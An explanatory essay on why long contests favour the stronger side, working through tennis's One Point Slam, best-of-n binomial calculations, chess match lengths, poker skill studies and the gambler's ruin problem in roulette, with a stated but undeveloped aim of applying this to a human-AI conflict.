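# Why long contests favour the stronger side: decisive events, upset rates and the case of humans against AI

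## What is an edge, and what counts as a decisive event?

How often the weaker side wins a contest depends partly on how much weaker it is and partly on how many separate events decide the result. A slightly better tennis player will usually win a match of two hundred points but will lose a single point almost half the time. In the One Point Slam, a tennis exhibition in Melbourne, each match is a single point. The same reasoning applies to casinos, team sports, coups and wars, and it bears on the disputed question of how a conflict between humans and advanced artificial intelligence would go.

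### The One Point Slam

On 14 January 2026, a few days before its main draw, the Australian Open held the second One Point Slam, a tennis tournament in which each match is a single point. Tennis Australia set the field at 48 players: 24 professionals, eight amateur state champions, eight qualifiers and eight wildcards chosen by the organisers (*1 Point Slam driven by Kia to move different at Opening Week*, 2025). SuperSport (2026) reported that the 16 top-seeded professionals skipped the first round and that players decided who served by playing rock, paper, scissors. The winner received A$1 million.

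Jordan Smith, a 29-year-old amateur who coaches at his family's tennis academy in Sydney, won the tournament by winning six points. Tennis Majors' *Jordan Smith stuns the stars to claim one point Slam glory* (2026) lists his opponents in order: the Australian rules footballer Bailey Smith; the professional Laura Pigossi; Jannik Sinner, the men's world number two and reigning Australian Open champion; Amanda Anisimova; Pedro Martínez; and, in the final, Joanna Garland, the women's number 117. Sinner put his only serve into the net, Anisimova hit a return long and Garland sent a backhand wide, as West recounts in *AO 1 Point Slam*. Martínez also missed a backhand. Jordan Smith had planned to "basically be a brick wall" and let the others miss, according to The Independent's *Australian amateur beats Jannik Sinner en route to AU$1m prize* (2026). Carlos Alcaraz, the men's number one, had already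 lost to Maria Sakkari on a failed drop shot.

The event illustrates the effect of a very short contest, but it is a poor way to measure how often an amateur can beat a professional over one point.

The rules favoured the amateurs on each point by giving them two serves and the professionals only one. In ordinary tennis, a server who misses gets a second try. In the data from Tennis Abstract's *Server's Advantage*, servers won 71.7% of points when the first serve landed and 50.2% when it missed. A professional with one serve is in the same position as an ordinary server who has already missed once, and so has almost no advantage from serving against an equal opponent. Against an amateur, the professional was presumably still more likely to win the point, but less so than in a normal match. Sinner, Coco Gauff and Frances Tiafoe all lost on faults after which they would normally have had a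 second, safer serve. Accounts differ on which players were limited to one serve. SuperSport reports that the limit covered anyone with a current ranking on the men's or women's tour, while Lewis (2026), in *Wham, Bam, Thank You, Slam*, reports that it covered only the top 100, in which case Garland would have had two serves in the final.

Many amateurs also tried. More than 5,000 players entered at over 235 clubs, according to the Australian Open's *1 Point Slam*, and 24 amateurs reached the main draw, according to Imhoff's *Best moment of the year!* If each of those 24 had, say, a one in a hundred chance of winning the title, the chance that some amateur would win was 24 in a hundred, because only one player can win and so the chances add up. An amateur winning would then be fairly ordinary, even though a win by any one amateur named in advance would be astonishing. A one-point tournament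 in Shanghai the following month had 512 amateurs and six international stars, according to China Daily's *Amateur takes 1-million-yuan prize at One-Point-Win event in Shanghai* (2026). An amateur won there too, but the amateurs outnumbered the stars by about 85 to one.

The story of Smith's win mostly leaves out the players who lost. Last Word on Sports' *Amateur Jordan Smith Stuns Jannik Sinner to Win $1 Million* (2026) notes that Smith was the only amateur in the last eight. The professionals as a group therefore did well. Smith also lost a seventh point that night, played for a car against the Queensland amateur Alec Reverente. Briscomb's *Aussie amateur beats AO champ for $1M. payday in 1 Point Slam* notes that a professional, Omar Jasika, won the 2025 edition, which began with 16 amateurs and 16 professionals. Smith was also stronger than a typical club player. He had won two national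 junior singles titles and three in doubles, and one of his fellow state champions had once ranked 570th in the world.

Lewis points out that players in an ordinary match "can find solace in repetition", because after a missed backhand there is another point to play. With only one point to play, Sinner guessed that his heart was beating about 200 times a minute. If top players serve worse when one point decides the match, then the format changed their chance of winning a point as well as the number of points, and nobody can separate the two effects using a single evening's results.

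### The terms

The probability per event is the chance, from 0 to 1, that a given side wins one event. Roger Federer said in a speech that he had won only about 54% of the points he played, a figure mmilanta discusses in *Optimal Tennis Match*. His average probability per point was therefore about 0.54. This average covers strong and weak opponents, and points on serve and return, so his chance on any particular point could be higher or lower.

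An edge is how far that probability exceeds one half. Federer's was 0.04. In *The One-Point Slam*, the mathematician Kit Yates writes this as p = 1/2 + a, where p is the better player's chance of winning a point and a is the edge. A player with p = 0.51 has an edge of 0.01.

A decisive event is a discrete event that counts towards the result of the contest. In tennis it is a point, whether the rally lasts one stroke or thirty. In other contests it may be a goal, a won game or a captured capital.

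The favourite is the side more likely to win the whole contest, and the underdog is its opponent. A player with an edge of 0.04 on every point is the favourite in the match. Before the final, Garland put her own chances at "50-50" (Kallet, 2026, *Garland steals the show at Australian Open's 1 Point Slam*). If she was right, that match had no favourite or underdog.

An upset is a win by the underdog. Yates instead defines it as an objectively worse player beating an objectively better one. The two definitions nearly always agree but can differ when there is a handicap. If the worse player gets enough extra serves to become the favourite, their win is an upset by Yates's definition but not by the one used here. The upset rate is the share of contests that end in an upset. For a contest of one event, it is one half minus the edge, so a player with Federer's average edge would lose 46% of one-point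 matches.

Independent trials are events whose chances do not depend on how earlier events turned out. A fair coin that has just come up heads five times still has an even chance of heads on the next toss. Tennis points would not be independent if missing an easy ball made a player tense and more likely to miss the next one. Most of the simple mathematics of contests assumes independence, but real contests vary widely in how closely they meet that assumption.

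Variance measures how widely results spread around their average. It is the average of the squared distances between each possible result and that average. A $1 bet on a fair coin wins or loses $1, so the average result is zero and the variance is 1. A $10 bet on the same coin also averages zero, but its variance is 100. Neither gambler has an edge, but the second can win or lose much more over an evening.

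### Edge, number of events, and scoring rule

People often fail to distinguish between how much better one side is, how many events decide the contest, and what rule turns those events into a result. Each can change while the others stay the same.

The serve rule in Melbourne reduced the professionals' edge on every point they served, but each match was still a single point.

Men's matches at the major tournaments are best of five sets, and most other professional matches are best of three. If points are independent, a match between two equal players averages 272 points in the longer format and 165 in the shorter, according to *Beyond the Federer paradox in tennis* (2026). The same two players could meet in both formats with the same edge on each point, and only the number of decisive events would differ.

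The scoring rule matters separately because it need not count every event equally. The Australian Academy of Science's *Tennis's quirky scoring system can lead to some oddball results* gives the example of Alice, who leads Bob 40–0 in the first game. Whether she wins the next point or loses two and then wins one, the match score becomes one game to nil, and any points Bob won in that game have no further effect on the result. Similarly, a player who wins the first set 6–0 and loses the next two 6–7 loses a best-of-three match despite winning 18 games to the opponent's 14.

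A scoring rule can also change substantially with little effect on the length of a match. Yates notes that in 2001 table tennis cut its games from 21 points to 11 and raised the number of games needed to win a match from two to four, so the minimum number of points needed to win rose only from 42 to 44. The aim was to stop one player from getting so far ahead in a long game that the rest of it became uninteresting. Yates finds that the balance between skill and luck stayed about the same.

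Confusing these often leads people to misjudge the gap in ability between players. Smith beat Sinner over a single point, which is far too little evidence that the two are closer than anyone had thought. Federer won 54% of his points, but this doesn't mean he was barely better than the players he beat. His matches ran to a hundred points or more, and the longer the match, the more likely a player with a small edge on each point is to win it.

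### Moves and decisive events

A contest can have far fewer decisive events than actions by the players. In a professional soccer match, the two teams make hundreds of passes but score only about three goals in total, and only the goals count toward the result. A best-of-seven table tennis match between equals takes about 109 points, according to *Beyond the Federer paradox in tennis*, and every point goes on the scoreboard. The soccer match is therefore much shorter when length is measured in decisive events rather than time.

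The passes still matter, because good passing raises a team's chance of scoring the next goal. Suppose one team's superior play gives it a 0.6 chance of scoring each goal. That 0.6 already includes the effect of hundreds of passes, tackles and runs, and about three goals at those odds then decide the match. An analyst who treated each pass as a separate trial would expect the better team to win nearly always, and would badly underestimate how often soccer produces upsets.

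The One Point Slam had the same structure on a smaller scale. Iga Świątek beat Flavio Cobolli after a hard rally, with a forehand he could not return. Associated Press' *Underdog millionaire as local amateur beats Sinner* (2026) reported that the final ended on the third stroke, and Sinner's match against Smith ended on the first. Each match was one decisive event. Świątek had more chances than Sinner to use her skill during the point, which may have improved her odds, but she too would have been out if she had lost it.

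In sport, the rules define what counts as a decisive event. Where they define several levels, as tennis does with points, games and sets, the natural choice is the smallest unit on the scoreboard. Outside sport there are usually no such rules. One war ends when the capital is captured, while in another the government moves to a different city and fights on. A battle may decide something, as a goal does, or only change the odds of a later event, as a pass does. Duration is a bad guide, as it is in soccer, because a ten-year war could have only two or three decisive events and a week of fighting could have dozens. Any claim that the stronger side is bound to win a long struggle therefore depends on how many decisive events it contains and whether they are even roughly independent.

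How often does the underdog win, given the size of the edge, the number of decisive events and the rule that combines them? In a contest that nobody designed, such as a coup, a long war or a conflict between humans and advanced AI, how many decisive events would there be, and which side would have the edge in them?

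## How quickly does a small edge become near-certain victory?

A favourite that wins each event with probability 0.6 has about a 65% chance of winning a best-of-three contest. The calculation is easiest if the two sides play all three events even when the first two have settled the result, which does not change who wins. The favourite wins all three with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. It can win exactly two in three ways, because the loss can come first, second or third, and each way has probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144. The total is 0.216 + 3 × 0.144 = 0.648.

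### The best-of-n formula

The same count works for any odd number of events n. If the favourite wins each event with probability p, it wins exactly k of them with probability C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of orders in which k wins and n − k losses can fall. Any k above n/2 wins the contest, so the favourite's chance is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

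Mathematicians call this a binomial sum. It assumes that the events are independent and that p is the same in each. For three values of p it gives the following chances of winning the contest:

| Chance of winning one event | Best of 11 | Best of 101 | Best of 1,001 | Best of 10,001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 53% | 58% | 74% | 98% |
| 0.55 | 63% | 84% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 0.60 | 75% | 98% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

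A favourite with an edge of 0.01 loses 42% of contests that last 101 events, and needs about 10,000 events to win 98% of the time. A favourite with an edge ten times as large, 0.10, reaches the same 98% in 101 events, about a hundredth as many.

### Average lead and random spread

An approximation explains this pattern in a way the exact binomial sum does not. The favourite's lead is its wins minus its losses. Each event adds 1 to the lead with probability 1/2 + a and subtracts 1 with probability 1/2 − a, where a is the edge. The lead therefore grows by an average of 2a per event, and after n events the average lead is 2an.

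Luck makes the actual lead vary around that average. The variance of one event is 1 − 4a², which is very close to 1 when the edge is small. Variances of independent events add up, so the variance after n events is about n. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of the variance, or about √n. The average lead thus grows faster than the spread, in proportion to n rather than √n.

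With an edge of 0.01, the average lead after 101 events is about 2 and the standard deviation is about 10, so luck matters much more than the edge. After 10,001 events, the average lead is about 200 and the standard deviation is about 100. The underdog now wins only if the result is at least two standard deviations below the average. With this many events, the lead approximately follows a normal distribution, so this happens about 2.3% of the time.

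The favourite's chance thus depends almost entirely on the average lead divided by the spread, which is 2a√n. The number of events needed for a given level of certainty therefore grows as 1/a², so halving the edge quadruples it. A 95% chance of victory takes roughly 0.68/a² events, which is about 65 for an edge of 0.10, 270 for 0.05 and 6,800 for 0.01.

Yates gives the same rule in another form for closely matched players. The favourite's chance of winning exceeds one half by an amount that grows with the edge times the square root of the number of points needed to win. Small changes in length therefore make little difference. A favourite that wins each game with probability 0.6 wins 68% of best-of-five series and 71% of best-of-seven series. *Are seven-game baseball playoffs fairer than five-game series* accounts for home advantage and finds that the two extra games make a series at most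 about 3.4 percentage points fairer.

American team sports provide a rough check on this rule of thumb. *How often does the best team win?* (2017) uses betting odds to estimate the strength of teams in four leagues. In a typical pairing on neutral ground, the better team wins 67% of the time in the National Basketball Association and 56% in Major League Baseball. The edges are 0.17 and 0.06, a ratio of about 2.8, so baseball should need about eight times as many games (2.8 squared) to separate its teams equally well, or 56 games to match a best-of-seven basketball series. In the paper's simulations of whole playoff tournaments, which include home advantage and the full range of gaps between teams, baseball needed series of about 75 games to match basketball, so the rule's estimate is somewhat low but roughly the right size.

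The rule also shows how hard it is to identify the best of many competitors. *Randomness in Competitions* (2012) and *How to Choose a Champion* both model a league in which the better team wins each game with a fixed probability above one half. In a league of N teams, neighbours in the ranking differ in their average chance of winning by an amount proportional to 1/N, so each team must play a number of games proportional to N² before the best one reliably finishes first. A normal season, where every team plays every other twice, has only 2(N − 1) games per team, so the best team often fails to win the league.

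### Hoeffding's bound

The normal approximation is good for long contests, but it is not exact. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved a bound that holds for a contest of any length. It limits the chance that a sum of independent quantities, each confined to a fixed range, exceeds its average by a given amount (MathWorld, *Hoeffding Inequality*).

Here the sum is the underdog's number of wins. Each event contributes 0 or 1, and the average total is (1/2 − a)n. To win the contest the underdog needs more than n/2, so it must beat its average by at least an. Putting that into Hoeffding's formula gives

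upset rate ≤ exp(−2a²n),

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. With an edge of 0.05, every further 139 events halve the bound.

The bound is cautious. For an edge of 0.01 and 10,001 events, it guarantees an upset rate below 13.5%, while the true rate is 2.3%. Guaranteeing a 95% chance of victory from the bound alone takes about 1.5/a² events, roughly twice what the approximation suggests. But the bound allows the edge to vary, as it does for a tennis player who has a larger chance on serve than on return, or a general who has a good position one day and a bad one the next. If the events are independent, the bound holds with a as the average edge. It can fail when early events change the chances in later ones.

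### Chess ratings and draws

Chess is a convenient test because it has a long-established measure of the gap between two players, the Elo rating. The formula turns a difference in ratings into an expected score per game:

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where D is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64 and a lead of 200 gives 0.76. The official table of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), has the same two values.

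An expected score is the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw, because a win counts 1, a draw 1/2 and a loss 0. A score of 0.64 per game could therefore come from 64 wins and 36 losses in 100 games, or from 39 wins, 50 draws and 11 losses. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) points out that the Elo method counts draws without specifying how likely they are, and works out the model of draws that the method implicitly assumes, in which draws are most common between equal players.

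Draws also change ratings. After each game, a player's rating changes by the actual score minus the expected score, multiplied by a constant. Under FIDE's rules, the constant is 10 for most players who have ever reached a rating of 2400. With that constant, a favourite with a 100-point lead who draws scores 0.5 instead of the expected 0.64 and loses 1.4 points.

World chess championship matches have varied in length. Max Euwe took the title from Alexander Alekhine in 1935 in a match of up to 30 games. For much of the later twentieth century the standard was 24 games, and the champion kept the title after a tie, as Mikhail Botvinnik did in 1951 and 1954, according to *A tiebreak win and the problem of draws* (2018). Some matches instead went to the first player to win six games, with draws not counting. Officials stopped one of these, between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, after 48 games,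 before either player had won six. Matches in the 2010s had 12 games, and in 2018 all 12 were drawn. The 2026 match in Geneva between Dommaraju Gukesh and Javokhir Sindarov has 14 games, according to IANS's *World Chess Championship* (2026).

### A match of 14 games

Suppose the favourite leads by 100 rating points and the match has 14 games. With no draws, the favourite wins each game with probability 0.64. The binomial sum gives a 79.4% chance of winning the match, an 11.8% chance of a 7–7 tie and an 8.8% chance of losing.

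If half the games end in draws, the result depends on what stays the same, such as the expected score of 0.64 or the 64-to-36 ratio of wins to losses.

| Assumption | Win, draw, loss in each game | Favourite wins match | Tie | Underdog wins match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No draws | 0.64, 0, 0.36 | 79.4% | 11.8% | 8.8% |
| Half drawn, same expected score | 0.39, 0.50, 0.11 | 91.9% | 4.5% | 3.6% |
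| Half drawn, same ratio of wins to losses | 0.32, 0.50, 0.18 | 71.5% | 11.4% | 17.1% |

Draws help the favourite if its expected score stays the same. When half the games are drawn and the favourite still scores 0.64 per game, its average lead after 14 games remains 3.9 wins, but the random spread falls from 3.6 to 2.4 because drawn games add nothing to it. To keep that score, the favourite must win 78% of the decisive games.

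At a fixed ratio of wins to losses, draws help the underdog by effectively shortening the match. The favourite still wins 64% of the decisive games, but there are only about seven of those instead of 14.

Researchers disagree about how ratings should account for draws. In the Davidson model, a standard one, the relative strength of two players equals the ratio of their wins to their losses, however often they draw. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) argues against this, because two wins and one loss show more superiority in three games than in a hundred games with 97 draws.

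Forecasts of chess matches usually start from Elo ratings, which fix the expected score whatever the draw rate. Under that assumption, Wilson (2013), in *Are the chess World Champions just lucky?*, finds that a lower draw rate makes an upset more likely. A simulation of the 2021 title match, *Carlsen vs. Nepomniachtchi*, shows the same effect in the tiebreaks, which use faster games with fewer draws. Magnus Carlsen won 69% of the simulated matches in the 14 slow games, lost 17% and tied the rest. In the first set of tiebreak games he won 56% and lost 20%, and in the next set, played faster still, he won 46% and lost 21%. Excluding ties, his share of the wins fell from 81% to 74% and then 69%. The tiebreaks also had fewer games, so the draw rate explains only part of the fall.

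Holding the expected score fixed is reasonable when the players' ratings come from games with about as many draws as the match will have, but it works badly if the draw rate changes a lot. A player cannot score 0.64 if more than 72% of the games are drawn, even by winning all the others. In top-level correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, the draw rate is well above that. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) finds that draws become more common as the players get stronger, until they are nearly inevitable, and that Elo ratings among the elite have stagnated as a result. When nearly every game is drawn, a long match contains few decisive events and the better player has little chance to pull ahead.

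### How long should a title match be?

If the favourite's expected score is 0.64 and half the games are drawn, lengthening the match from 14 games to 24 raises the favourite's chance of winning from 92% to about 97%. That expected score corresponds to a rating gap of 100 points, which is large for a title match. If the favourite leads by only 20 points, the expected score is 0.53, and the favourite wins a 14-game match about 55% of the time, ties 14% and loses 31%. Raising the chance of winning to 95% would take more than 400 games. A world championship match of any length that organisers would pay for is therefore a weak test of which of two closely matched players is better.

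Wilson suggests that an unscrupulous official could use the length of a match to favour one player. An official who wanted Viswanathan Anand to keep his title would have pushed for a long match in 2012 against Boris Gelfand, whom Anand was expected to beat, and a short one in 2013 against Carlsen, who was probably stronger.

The rule for ties can matter as much as the number of games. Wilson simulated 24-game matches between equal players, with 66% of games drawn, and 13.9% of the matches ended in a tie. If the champion keeps the title on a tie, he keeps it 57% of the time. Bobby Fischer proposed that his 1975 match with Karpov continue until someone won ten games, with Fischer keeping the title at 9–9. Under that rule, a champion facing an equal opponent would keep the title 59.3% of the time.

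These calculations treat the games as independent, which would be wrong if players who are ahead played for draws. Wilson found that in championship matches since 1966, 67.8% of games were drawn when one player led by at least two points, which was not significantly higher than usual.

### When does skill outweigh luck?

Courts in several countries have had to decide whether poker is a game of skill or chance, because the law often treats the two differently. The answer depends on how long the contest lasts, since the stronger player's chance of winning rises with its length. Researchers have measured how much play it takes for skill to show in the results.

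Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015) propose in *Beyond Chance?* that skill predominates over chance once the better player is ahead more than 75% of the time. Suppose either skill decides the result, in which case the better player always wins, or a fair coin does. If the two are equally likely, the better player wins half the time through skill and another quarter through luck, which adds up to 75%.

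They applied this to about 600,000 accounts at an online poker site from October 2009 to September 2010, covering 456 million player-hands (each hand counts once for every player in it). They ranked everyone who had played at least 1,000 hands in the first six months and took the best 1% and the worst 1%. They then drew hands at random from each group's play in the second six months and compared the winnings, repeating this 25,000 times for each number of hands. Because these hands came from the later period, a lucky streak that affected a player's ranking did not also count in the comparison.

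The better group was ahead 75% of the time after 1,471 hands, which is 19 to 25 hours at a single table. It was behind 47% of the time after 10 hands, 43% after 100, 29% after 1,000 and 4% after 10,000.

Poker hands differ from points in tennis because the amount won varies, but the square-root rule still applies if the edge is measured as the average gain per hand relative to the spread per hand. Starting only from the 75% at 1,471 hands, the rule predicts that the better group should be behind 48%, 43%, 29% and 4% of the time at the four lengths, almost exactly what the simulation found. The fit is close partly because the simulation drew hands at random, which makes them independent. Over a single hand, the gap between the best and worst 1% of players is equivalent to an edge of only about 0.009.

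The threshold depends heavily on which players are compared. When Potter van Loon and colleagues compared the top and bottom tenths of players instead, the threshold rose to 6,512 hands. They also note that the two groups mostly played opponents outside those groups. If strong players had faced weak ones directly, skill would probably have shown in fewer hands.

*Measuring skill and chance in games* (Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler, 2020) compares different games on one scale by fitting Elo ratings to large sets of results, including 4.25 million chess games and 191,704 two-player poker tournaments with a $3.50 entry fee. Ratings bunch together in games that are mostly luck, because nobody wins much more than half the time, and spread out when skill matters more. For each game, the paper calculates how often a player rated one standard deviation above an opponent would win, and how many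 matches that player would need for a 75% chance of winning more than half of them.

| Game | Chance of winning one match | Matches needed for 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 83.3% | 1 |
| Tennis | 77.9% | 1 |
| Chess | 72.9% | 3 |
| Backgammon | 53.6% | 89 |
| Poker, two players | 53.3% | 105 |
| Crazy eights, two players | 52.2% | 239 |

The chess figure uses the expected score as the chance of winning, so it ignores the effect of draws. The last three rows follow the inverse-square rule closely. For example, crazy eights has two thirds of poker's edge and needs a little over twice as many matches.

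To decide whether a game is mostly luck, Duersch and colleagues replaced half of the chess results with random ones and used the spread of ratings in this mixture as a benchmark. Poker ratings were less spread out than the benchmark, and about as spread out as those of chess with three quarters of the results replaced.

The 105 matches here are not directly comparable with the 1,471 hands in the other study, because each match is a whole tournament of many hands and the two players are only one standard deviation apart. Duersch and colleagues estimate that a player at the 99th percentile beats one at the 1st percentile in 66.9% of two-player tournaments. At that rate, the stronger player needs five tournaments to have more than a 75% chance of winning most of them.

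Raising the stronger side's chance of winning from 75% to 95% takes about six times as many events, whatever the size of the edge. For the best and worst 1% of online players, reaching 95% takes nearly 9,000 hands. For two tournament players one standard deviation apart, it takes about 620 tournaments. Duersch and colleagues suggest that professionals can make a living from such a small edge because they play many tables at once and seek out weak opponents. They also need enough money to survive losing streaks.

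## Why does the casino win, and how much does the size of the stake matter?

Gambler's ruin is the problem in which two sides bet against each other repeatedly until one has lost its whole stake. Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat first solved it, and Christiaan Huygens published it in 1657, according to *A Note on the History of the Gambler's Ruin Problem* (2013). A professional poker player with a small edge can still go broke, because an early losing streak may take all their money before they have played enough hands for the edge to outweigh luck. An early losing streak is less decisive in a best-of-n contest, because a side that falls behind can often still catch up.

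### The formula

From here on, a is one side's stake rather than the edge, and b is the other side's stake. Each bet moves one unit from the loser to the winner. The first side wins each bet with probability p and loses it with probability q = 1 − p. Stakes are measured in bets, so they depend on the size of the bet as well as on the money. A player with $100 has a stake of 100 when betting $1 at a time, but a stake of only 1 when betting it all at once.

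Norton (2022), in *The Gambler's Ruin*, derives the result by asking how a side's prospects change with each unit it holds. Let W(z) be the first side's chance of winning the contest when it has z units. The next bet takes it to z + 1 or z − 1, so

W(z) = pW(z + 1) + qW(z − 1).

Because p + q = 1, the left side also equals pW(z) + qW(z). Rearranging gives

W(z + 1) − W(z) = r[W(z) − W(z − 1)], where r = q/p.

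Each extra unit therefore adds r times as much to the chance of winning as the unit before it. A side with no units has lost, so W(0) = 0. If the first unit adds d, then a units give a chance of

W(a) = d(1 + r + r² + … + rᵃ⁻¹).

A side that holds all a + b units has won, so the same sum carried on to a + b terms must equal 1. Dividing the first sum by the second removes d. If p is one half, then r = 1, every term is the same, and the chance of winning is

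a/(a + b).

Otherwise the two sums are geometric series, and the chance is

(1 − rᵃ)/(1 − rᵃ⁺ᵇ).

### Roulette and the house edge

An American roulette wheel has 18 red pockets, 18 black pockets and two green zeros. A bet on red pays even money, so a winning player gains as much as they bet, but it wins only 18 times in 38, or 47.4% of the time. The house edge, which is the average share of each bet that the casino keeps, is 20/38 − 18/38, or 5.26%. If "edge" instead means how far the casino's chance of winning exceeds one half, it is 0.026, which is half the house edge on an even-money bet. *The science of the casino* (Haghani, 2025) gives a house edge of 2.7% for wheels with a single zero.

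Suppose a player has $100 and wants $200. Betting it all on red succeeds 47.4% of the time. With $1 bets on red, both stakes are 100 and r is 10/9, so the formula gives a chance of about 1 in 37,650.

| Size of each bet | Player's stake | Chance of reaching $200 | Average number of bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 | 47.4% | 1 |
| $50 | 2 | 44.8% | 4 |
| $25 | 4 | 39.6% | 16 |
| $10 | 10 | 25.9% | 92 |
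| $5 | 20 | 10.8% | 298 |
| $1 | 100 | 0.003% | 1,900 |

The house edge is the same in every row, but a player who makes small bets wagers far more in total. One $100 bet costs the player $5.26 on average. Ninety-two bets of $10 total about $920, and the casino keeps $48 of that on average. After 1,900 bets of $1, the average loss is the whole $100.

Bringing more money hardly helps. In *Gambler's Ruin*, Lehman, Leighton and Meyer consider a player who starts with $500 and makes $1 bets, hoping to win $100. The player would succeed five times in six if the bets were fair, but in American roulette the chance is less than 1 in 37,000, even for a player who starts with $5 billion. As the bets add up, the average loss grows faster than the random spread, just as a favourite's average lead does in a best-of-n contest. The chance of being $100 ahead is greatest after about 1,900 bets, and even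 then it requires a result 4.6 standard deviations above the average. A player who doesn't reach the target early has usually fallen too far behind to recover.

Casinos also have much more money than their customers, but this would not make them a profit without the house edge. If the bets were fair, a player who never stopped would eventually go broke against a casino with unlimited funds. But a player who started with $1 million, bet $1 at a time and stopped when $100 ahead would reach that target more than 99.99% of the time. They would lose the whole million in the remaining cases, so their average result would be exactly zero. In a fair game, the size of the stakes changes how often each side wins without changing the average result.

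A casino's money protects it from bad luck, and with a house edge this large it doesn't need much. If it can cover 100 even-money bets of the largest size it accepts, the chance that a player making that bet forever will bankrupt it is also less than 1 in 37,000.

Nevada's results are about as steady as this suggests. The Center for Gaming Research's *Nevada Table Games* (2026) lists the state's monthly hold, which is the share casinos keep of the money players exchange for chips. From January 2004 to February 2026, leaving out two months when the casinos were closed, it gives 264 monthly results each for blackjack, craps, roulette and baccarat. The state's casinos as a whole made money on all four games in every one of those months. The lowest hold was 2.91%, in baccarat in September 2020, and roulette's hold never fell below 9.17%.

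The average hold in roulette was 18.84%, much higher than the house edge, because players bet the same chips several times before they leave. Betting each chip about 3.6 times at a house edge of 5.26% would produce that hold. Baccarat's monthly hold varied about twice as much as blackjack's, probably because a few players who make very large bets account for much of the money.

A single casino with a few rich customers faces more risk than the state as a whole. Hannum and Cabot (2005), in *Casino Math*, write that casino operators usually "are not gambling" because they can rely on the mathematics. They also describe the owner of a large Las Vegas casino who lost heavily to several high rollers and spent an evening spreading salt around the building to drive off bad spirits. Such losses are normal when a casino takes a few large bets.

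### Bold play

A player who cannot change the odds can still choose how much to bet. In a 1965 book, Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out how to bet for the best chance of reaching a target sum, and Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* sets out the proof. Their solution, bold play, is to bet everything each time, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. No strategy gives a better chance of reaching the target than bold play if the bets are independent, pay even money and have a fixed chance of winning below one half.

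For example, a player with $75 who wants $100 bets $25. If that bet loses, the player bets the remaining $50. The chance of success is 0.474 + 0.526 × 0.474, or 72.3%.

| Starting money, with a target of $100 | Fair game | Roulette, bold play | Roulette, $1 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 25% | 22.4% | 0.03% |
| $50 | 50% | 47.4% | 0.5% |
| $75 | 75% | 72.3% | 7.2% |

Bold play works because it keeps down the total amount bet. Every bet costs the player the house edge times its size, on average. A player who stops at either zero or $100 finishes with an average of $100 times the chance of success, so

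chance of success = (starting money − house edge × average total bet)/$100.

The starting money and the house edge are fixed, so the player can only change the total bet. With bold play, the player with $75 bets an average of $51 in total and loses an average of $2.70, which lowers the chance of success from 75% to 72.3%.

Other strategies can do as well as bold play. Siegrist describes one that begins by aiming for half the target. With $60 and a target of $100, a bold player bets $40. A player using Siegrist's alternative bets $10 and, if that loses, bets the remaining $50. A player who follows either strategy throughout reaches the target about 56% of the time. Small bets do no harm if the plan keeps the total amount bet low.

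*On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos*, by Chen, notes that the theorem also covers bets that do not pay even money, provided they are unfavourable or fair. If the casino limits the size of bets, bold play is still best when the limit divides the target exactly, such as a $25 limit with a $100 target, but Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth (1972) show in *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* that it may not be best with some other limits. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* cites Dubins's finding that bold play need not be best if the player's chance of winning a bet depends on how much money they have, even when that chance is always below one half. This exception matters for underdogs outside casinos, who can seldom count on fixed odds.

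A player with an edge should instead always bet the smallest amount allowed. *Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities* credits the mathematician Ross with the proof. Siegrist shows that if there is no minimum bet, such a player can bring the chance of success as close to certainty as they like by making the bets small enough. A casino has an edge, so it has good reason to cap bets.

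### Unequal stakes

The two sides often start with different amounts to lose. The table gives a side's chance of winning for various stakes and three values of p, its chance of winning each bet.

| Own stake | Opponent's stake | p = 0.50 | p = 0.51 | p = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 60% | 88% |
| 10 | 100 | 9% | 33% | 87% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 33% | 87% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 2% | 55% | 98% |
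| 100 | 1,000 | 9% | 98% | over 99.99% |

A side with 10 units and no edge almost always loses to one with 1,000. If the smaller side has a 0.55 chance of winning each bet, it wins the contest 87% of the time. With that edge, increasing the opponent's stake from 10 to 1,000 makes almost no difference, but doubling the favoured side's own stake to 20 cuts its chance of losing from 13% to 2%.

Each extra unit adds r times as much to the chance of winning as the one before. With p = 0.55, r is 0.82, so the first unit is worth 18 percentage points, the second 15 and the tenth only 3. The opponent's 1,000 units continue this series and together account for the remaining 13 points. In a fair game, r is 1 and every unit is worth the same, whichever side holds it.

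Lehman and colleagues prove the same point with poker chips, an idea they credit to Pascal. Each chip is worth r times the chip before it, counting up from the bottom of one side's stack and then down from the top of the opponent's. Each side always bets its top chip. A side with an edge risks a more valuable chip to win a less valuable one, which exactly offsets its better odds, so every bet is fair in terms of value. By the fair-game rule, a side's chance of winning is then its share of the total value. Most of the weaker side's chips are so far down the series that they are worth almost nothing.

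A side with an edge is in danger mainly at the start. If it survives the early bets, its winnings build up on average and give it a larger cushion against bad luck. When the opponent's stake is large, the favoured side's chance of ruin is close to rᵃ, which does not depend on b.

A player with an edge can still go broke, even with unlimited time. *Ruin Probabilities for Strategies with Asymmetric Risk* (Whelan, 2025) gives the example of a player who starts with 100 units and wins each bet with probability 0.505. The player has roughly a 13.5% chance of going broke before reaching any target that is much larger than the starting money. Starting with 200 units would reduce that chance to 1.8%.

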